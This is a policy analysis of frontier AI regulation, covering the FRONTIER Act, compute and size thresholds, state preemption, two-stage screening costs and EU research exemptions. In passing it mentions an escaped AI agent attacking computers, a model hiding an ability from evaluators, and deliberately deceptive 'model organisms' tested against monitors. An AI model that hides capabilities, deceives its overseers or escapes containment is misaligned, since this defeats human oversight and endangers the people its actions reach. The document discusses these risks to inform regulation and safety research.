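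Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. This better protects companies from an official who wants to punish them for political reasons. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $1.2 billion during a 45-day suspension, so a mistaken or malicious order could do a lot of damage. But an escaped agent can attack many computers in the hours it takes to find a judge. Congress could let the Commerce Secretary act alone for a few days and require a judge's approval after that.

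### Equal models, unequal duties

Suppose two companies release models that are equally good at breaking into web browsers. Under rules tiered by company size, one needs outside verification because it has spent $12 billion on AI over three years and has the revenue to match. The other has spent $900 million and only has to report on its models and incidents. Maldonado objects to the compute threshold because models with identical capabilities may fall under different rules. Her objection applies at least as well to tiers based on company size.

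There are good reasons to treat the two companies differently. The larger one probably has more customers, so a flaw in its model would affect more people. It can also afford more. If verification costs $20 million a year, that is 0.6% of yearly AI spending for a company at the $10 billion threshold, but 6% for one at the $1 billion threshold. Tiers also partly address Maldonado's complaint that broad rules act as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. A smaller frontier developer would pay only for a few reports.

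Small size is a much worse reason to exempt a developer from tests for dangerous abilities than from paperwork. If an attacker uses a model to break into someone's computer, the harm to the victim doesn't depend on how much the developer spent. A small developer may also have weaker security than a large one, and it is less able to pay for the harm. It would make more sense to vary the paperwork by developer size and require the same basic safety tests for every model above the compute threshold.

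### Small firms and stolen models

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that company-based rules could miss too much if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. They have no "very good answer" to this. If only a manageable number of smaller firms could build models with these abilities, a second set of company-based rules might cover them. Otherwise they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Strict limits on who may own powerful models might also help, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

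They reply that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary in that world, because the most advanced models would bring new risks. That seems right, and it is a good reason to regulate large companies, but it doesn't justify exempting smaller ones.

A stolen model is harder to deal with because the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model or started to. A thief who only runs one isn't a developer, and an emergency order wouldn't bind him unless he knew about it and was working with the company. To prevent theft, the bill requires large developers to explain how they protect their weights. Smaller frontier developers don't have to, even though their weights may be easier to steal.

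The bill is also unclear about people who adapt open-weight models. Its compute total includes "the original training run" and later fine-tuning, but it doesn't specify whether the same company must have done both. If different companies can have done them, a start-up that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model into its own chatbot could count as a frontier developer without having trained anything large. Congress should settle this in the text so that start-ups can tell whether the rules apply to them.

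### Can a company split itself up?

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that other areas of law have dealt with this problem for years. Courts can sometimes look past a sham company to its owner, and banking regulators treat companies under common control as connected. Evasion would also be easy to spot because so few firms can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

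The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, so a company would gain nothing by splitting its $1.2 billion of spending among four subsidiaries. But the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a parent that owns a laboratory directly. A court might well read it more sensibly, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

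Partnerships are harder to cover with a size test. A large technology company could own 30% of each of three laboratories, supply their processors and see their research without controlling any of them. The test wouldn't combine the laboratories' spending, even if they shared their best methods. The arrangement may be honest, so rules against evasion wouldn't catch it. One reason to keep a compute threshold as well is that each laboratory would still have to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

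### Should a federal law replace the state ones?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would override state rules for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still receive incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they don't fall under any of those three subjects.

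The June 2026 discussion draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but Section 9 has no end date. ArcaMax reports that Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His group was more positive about the July bill, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) suggests.

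The timing is also a problem. Large developers wouldn't need a safety framework under the bill until a year after it became law, and verification would start no earlier than a year after the government licensed a verifier able to take on the work. Section 9 has no such delay, so California's requirement to publish a framework could lapse months before the federal one began. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, a position that is hard to argue against.

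Technology companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association trade group, told a Washington panel on December 1 that states might define AI products differently, and that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith). His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

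That argument is strongest for rules that apply to thousands of businesses. It is much weaker for frontier laws. Only three states have enacted them, and the laws use nearly the same definitions and place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a company can meet New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one by reporting to both states within 72 hours. The industry would have a better case if another twenty states wrote their own definitions.

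On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would turn the federal ceiling back into a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. The answer won't always be obvious, because a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, making its law stricter than the federal bill in one way and laxer in another. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would resolve most such cases, but companies would have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

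### After the November elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Her new version, whose full text she hasn't released, would protect stricter state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

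The existing bill has little time left. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, as part of a package with eleven other AI bills.

A new version would probably pass the House if Democrats stayed united. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join. If President Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That makes Obernolte's support valuable. The original bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm expects Democrats to press for frontier safety rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain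 under divided government.

The bill also faces competing proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell has a framework that would require prompt reports of safety incidents, and Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state senator, will join the House in January with his own proposal for independently verified safety standards. He seems unlikely to vote for a bill that would override the state laws he wrote.

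States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and in Utah the Republican Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his frontier bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that the version that failed this year used the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Unless Congress acts first, a frontier developer's duties in 2027 will come mainly from California, New York and Illinois.

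## How should the tests be combined, and who is misclassified?

Every criterion for spotting dangerous AI work misclassifies some work, but some criteria are much quicker to apply than others. A developer can estimate training compute in minutes, whereas a good capability test may take months. A regulator can therefore use compute estimates to rule out almost all developers and run capability tests only on the few who remain, which is the order that Koessler and colleagues recommend.

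### Two-stage screening

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 AI projects and 20 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 16 of the dangerous projects and 30 harmless ones. Evaluators then test those 46 for dangerous capabilities and are right 90% of the time.

| | Dangerous projects | Harmless projects |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 9,980 |
| Above the compute threshold | 16 | 30 |
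| Judged dangerous by the tests | About 14 | 3 |

Full duties would then apply to about 17 projects, including three harmless ones (false positives). Five or six dangerous projects would avoid those duties (false negatives), four of them because they fall below the compute threshold.

Without the compute threshold, evaluators would have to test every project. They would find 18 of the 20 dangerous projects but wrongly flag 998 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged projects would be dangerous. At $1 million per test, they would spend $10 billion instead of $46 million.

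Even perfect tests would miss the four dangerous projects below the compute threshold. If the regulator lowered the threshold until it flagged 19 dangerous projects and 300 harmless ones, about 17 dangerous projects would face full duties after testing and three would escape them. The 273 extra tests would cost about $100 million for each additional dangerous project found. That could be worth paying if each one threatened a trillion-dollar disaster, but the number of harmless projects under full duties would also rise from three to 30.

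Brundage and colleagues suggest reducing such errors by letting officials who understand the technology grant quick exemptions. An official might need only an afternoon to see that a large translation model doesn't need a three-month test. If she cleared 20 of the 30 harmless projects this way, she would save $20 million, but she might occasionally clear a dangerous one.

The example also assumes that the tests' errors are random. If a model hides an ability, the same test may miss it every time, so evaluators would need a different test to find it.

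### Matching the duty to the threshold

A threshold can be too broad for one duty but fine for another. The table compares what four duties might cost harmless developers, again with invented numbers. It covers three groups of harmless projects: those above the lower compute threshold, those above the original threshold, and those that the tests wrongly judge dangerous.

| Duty | Cost to one developer | Cost to 300 | Cost to 30 | Cost to 3 |
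|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-page notice to the government | $2,000 | $600,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Published safety plan | $200,000 | $60 million | $6 million | $600,000 |
| Yearly outside audit | $2 million | $600 million | $60 million | $6 million |
| Licence, including the cost of delay | $50 million | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $150 million |

A government could ask all 300 for a notice at little cost, but making them all wait for a licence would be excessive. An order to halt work should apply to even fewer than a licence requirement, because a company can lose its main product.

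The lighter duties also achieve less. Officials learn from a notice that a project exists, outsiders can use a published plan to compare a company's promises with its conduct, and an auditor can check whether the company is telling the truth. Of the four, only a licence normally prevents a project from going ahead without prior approval.

Using several thresholds therefore makes sense. The government could require notices above the lower compute threshold, safety plans above the higher one, and audits only for projects that test as dangerous. That would cost the harmless developers in the example about $13 million, excluding the cost of the tests. Officials could also use the notices to decide which suspicious projects below the higher threshold to test.

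Anderljung and colleagues discuss two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would allow a company to release a frontier model widely only if it met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would apply earlier, and might require the company to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before starting a training run. Some American laws already apply at this earlier stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

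Anderljung and colleagues would license only the highest-risk work, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing the models of the time could be excessive. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking provides much of the evidence needed to meet the first condition. The second is harder to judge, because governments have little experience of requiring audits at frontier companies. A licensing agency would also need enough experts to avoid depending on the companies it regulates.

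Legislators also have to decide how precisely to write each duty. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a fixed testing protocol, with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to meet the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. Principles adapt better to new risks but cost more to enforce.

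For frontier companies, Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles and close supervision, then add more rules as good practices emerge. A company might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its model is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the company's offices. Schuett and colleagues think officials can judge a company's safety practices much more easily than they can specify those practices in detail.

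This approach only works for a small number of companies. If five officials needed three months to review each safety case, 17 projects would take about 21 years of staff time, and 319 projects would take about 400. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires, which is reasonable for OpenAI but not for a university group. They recommend a lighter approach for the vast majority of AI systems.

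Duties that apply to many developers should therefore be precise rules. A graduate student can report how much compute she used, but she would struggle to follow an instruction to reduce risk to an acceptable level.

### Six test cases

The table applies the five criteria to six imaginary projects. "Yes" means that the criterion would single out the project for special rules.

| Project | Use | Kind of research | Training compute | Capability | Developer's size |
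|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's classifier for cancer scans | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A university's fine-tuned version of an open-weight model | No | Unclear | Unclear | Only if the original is dangerous | No |
| A start-up's protein model | No | Yes, if its data include dangerous viruses | No | Possibly | No |
| A popular open-source agent tool | Depends on the user | No | No | Depends on the model | No |
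| A frontier model kept for internal use | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A safety laboratory's deceptive test models | No | Yes | No | Possibly | No |

Only the use criterion flags the hospital classifier. This is the right result, because the classifier could miss a patient's cancer but couldn't cause a catastrophe. Frontier regulators should leave it to medical regulators to check.

Suppose a university physics department fine-tunes a very large open-weight model on its own papers, adding some knowledge of physics and nothing dangerous. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's compute total, like the FRONTIER Act's, includes the original training run, so the department might count as a frontier developer after a few hours of its own training. New York exempts academic research, but the exemption would not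 cover a start-up that did the same thing.

A capability test wouldn't help much either, because it would mostly measure what the original model could already do. It would be more useful to check whether the department has removed the model's refusals or taught it something dangerous.

The start-up with the protein model is too small for a size threshold, and its model is too small for a compute threshold. Anderljung and colleagues leave narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI because a model built to find toxic compounds may need more targeted laws. Brundage and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds for particular dangers could trigger audits of such systems.

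The regulator in the screening example could also ask at the first stage whether a model's training data include data on any virus on a list of dangerous pathogens. Suppose this question identifies two of the four dangerous projects that the compute threshold missed, along with 20 harmless vaccine projects. Testing all 22 would cost $22 million and would probably catch both dangerous ones. At about $12 million for each dangerous project found, this is much cheaper than lowering the compute threshold for everyone.

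**The agent tool.** Volunteers publish a free program that lets any language model browse the web and run commands, and two million people download it. The volunteers haven't trained anything, so compute thresholds don't apply to them. The tool might be useless for hacking with an old model and dangerous with the newest one.

The developer of a powerful model can test it with popular tools attached, which the volunteers can't do for every model that might come out. The volunteers could reasonably have a different duty, such as fixing security flaws promptly, because one flaw would expose two million users. A threshold based on the number of users would suit that duty.

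Most of the criteria single out the internal frontier model, and the events of 2026 suggest that this classification is correct. The use criterion misses it because the model has no customers. Companies can keep models internal for a long time. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it.

California's law requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, describes whether the EU's AI Act covers such use as an open question. The act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Its preamble also treats a general-purpose model as on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Under this reading, an agent that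 writes code for a company's staff in Dublin could bring the underlying model within the law.

The opposing argument is that the act mentions only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models, and a company that keeps a model to itself hasn't sold or given it to anyone. Pistillo replies that the act might then, oddly, cover weak internal systems but exempt those built on the most capable models. That is a good reason to prefer his reading. But the EU would do better to amend the text than to leave it to a court, especially as it is debatable whether "in the Union" covers a model that only staff in San Francisco use.

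Some safety researchers build models with a dangerous trait in order to study it. They call these "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use. A laboratory might train a small model to lie about its goals, then test whether a monitoring program detects the lies. A ban with no compute threshold on AI that can deceive people would forbid this work, even though it might help make larger models safer.

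Pistillo thinks such work could fall under the EU's exemption for scientific research. He compares this to EU chemicals law, which requires scientific research to take place in controlled conditions and use less than one tonne of a substance a year. For AI, this would mean small experiments in secure conditions. The comparison is useful because a deceptive model is far more worrying if it can also break into networks. A frontier company that wants to make its best model deceptive for an experiment should first have to show an inspector that the model can't get out.

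### How the law protects academic research

The EU's AI Act has two main research exemptions. One covers AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development, including commercial work, before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. The act's preamble gives respect for the freedom of science as one reason for the exemptions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 25*).

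Computer scientists routinely put their models online so that others can check their results. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warn that this may count as placing a model on the market, even if the download is free. A university that published a high-risk system might then have to manage its risks and document it for as long as it remained in use. The fine for breaking some of these rules can reach €15 million.

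The act's separate exemption for open-source software doesn't solve this problem, because it excludes high-risk systems. Neither research exemption protects work on prohibited practices, and using a system for one of those practices can alone break the law.

A university could reply that it isn't engaged in commercial activity, which the act requires for something to count as made available on the market. Under EU guidance, occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't usually count as commercial. But Wernick and Meding point out that non-profit organisations can also engage in commercial activity. The university's argument seems stronger for a student who uploads one model than for an institute that regularly develops software with companies.

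The leaf team has little to worry about, since its classifier isn't in a regulated class. The problem is more serious for a university team that publishes software for reading cancer scans. Wernick and Meding want the EU to confirm that researchers may publish their work, perhaps with a label saying it doesn't yet comply with product rules. Until then, they advise researchers to publish a model's weights without a working application and to state that the model is only for research. They admit that such statements may not fully protect anyone. The rules for medical products don't apply until August 2028, so the EU has time to clarify the law.

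Testing in hospitals raises a similar problem. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* distinguishes technical checks from tests of a system's clinical purpose. Checking that a classifier can read files from a scanner may still count as development. Using it on patients to see whether it helps doctors find cancer could be real-world testing, which the development exemption doesn't cover. The article describes ways someone might try to exploit the boundary, such as adding live patient data to a supposedly simulated environment.

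New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which New York research institutions share computing power. California has no academic exemption. Its compute threshold excludes nearly all university projects, but a university that crossed that threshold might not be excluded by the revenue threshold, because a large university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year.

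New York's phrase "to the extent" is valuable because it exempts a university's academic research rather than everything the university does. A university that sold a frontier model to banks could hardly call the sales academic research. The exemption for Empire AI has no such limit in its text.

A company might still try to avoid regulation by working through a university. It could pay the university to train a frontier model, call the project research, and later take over the finished weights. The university could claim the exemption, and the company could claim that it never trained the model. Wernick and Meding worry about a similar abuse in the EU and think any freedom to publish should exclude companies developing commercial products.

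Legislators could prevent this by ending the exemption when a frontier model leaves the university or starts doing commercial work, and by transferring the developer's duties to whoever takes it over. They could also exempt academics from audits and safety plans but still require them to file a one-page notice and follow rules on containing dangerous models. Very few university projects would be large enough for this to matter, but a model that could break into networks would be just as harmful if it came from a university.

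### Choosing and updating thresholds

In the report that California's governor commissioned, Bommasani and colleagues describe four kinds of threshold, based on the developer, the cost of making the model, the model's properties or its effects on society. The choice should depend on the rule's purpose. For example, legislators might use revenue or the number of employees to spare small firms, and tests of the relevant capabilities to prevent misuse.

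Bommasani and colleagues then ask when the value can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does fairly well on all three, whereas test results are available only after training and the number of users only after release. Outside checks matter because companies may otherwise decide that a rule doesn't apply to them. The report says this kind of discretion led to widespread noncompliance with an earlier AI rule in New York.

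Bommasani and colleagues agree that compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. They also caution against using ordinary measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek was small but produced influential models, while a huge company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI.

Later that year, California nevertheless combined a compute threshold with a company's total revenue. The law therefore has two stages, but the second measures the developer's size, not the model's danger. In the screening example, suppose four of the 16 dangerous projects above the compute threshold belong to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Those four would escape the heaviest duties, as would the four the compute threshold had already missed. A large company with a harmless model would still have those duties, because no test result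 could exempt it.

Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace a measure as well as change its value. If better algorithms let small models do what only large ones can do today, the compute threshold in the example might catch 10 of the 20 dangerous projects instead of 16. The regulator might then need to rely more on training data or capability tests.

Officials would also need a way to notice the decline, and random checks wouldn't help much. If evaluators randomly tested 100 of the 9,954 projects below the original threshold, they would have about a 4% chance of including any of the four dangerous ones, and they would wrongly flag about ten harmless projects.

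Incident reports are a better source of evidence because they can draw attention to projects that nobody thought to test. Bommasani and colleagues recommend mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow list of harms so that officials don't receive too many trivial cases. They warn that people often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it, as has happened with vaccine reactions, and suggest that some legal protection for those who report might help. If several serious reports in one year came from projects below the compute threshold, the regulator would have good reason to lower the threshold or add another test.
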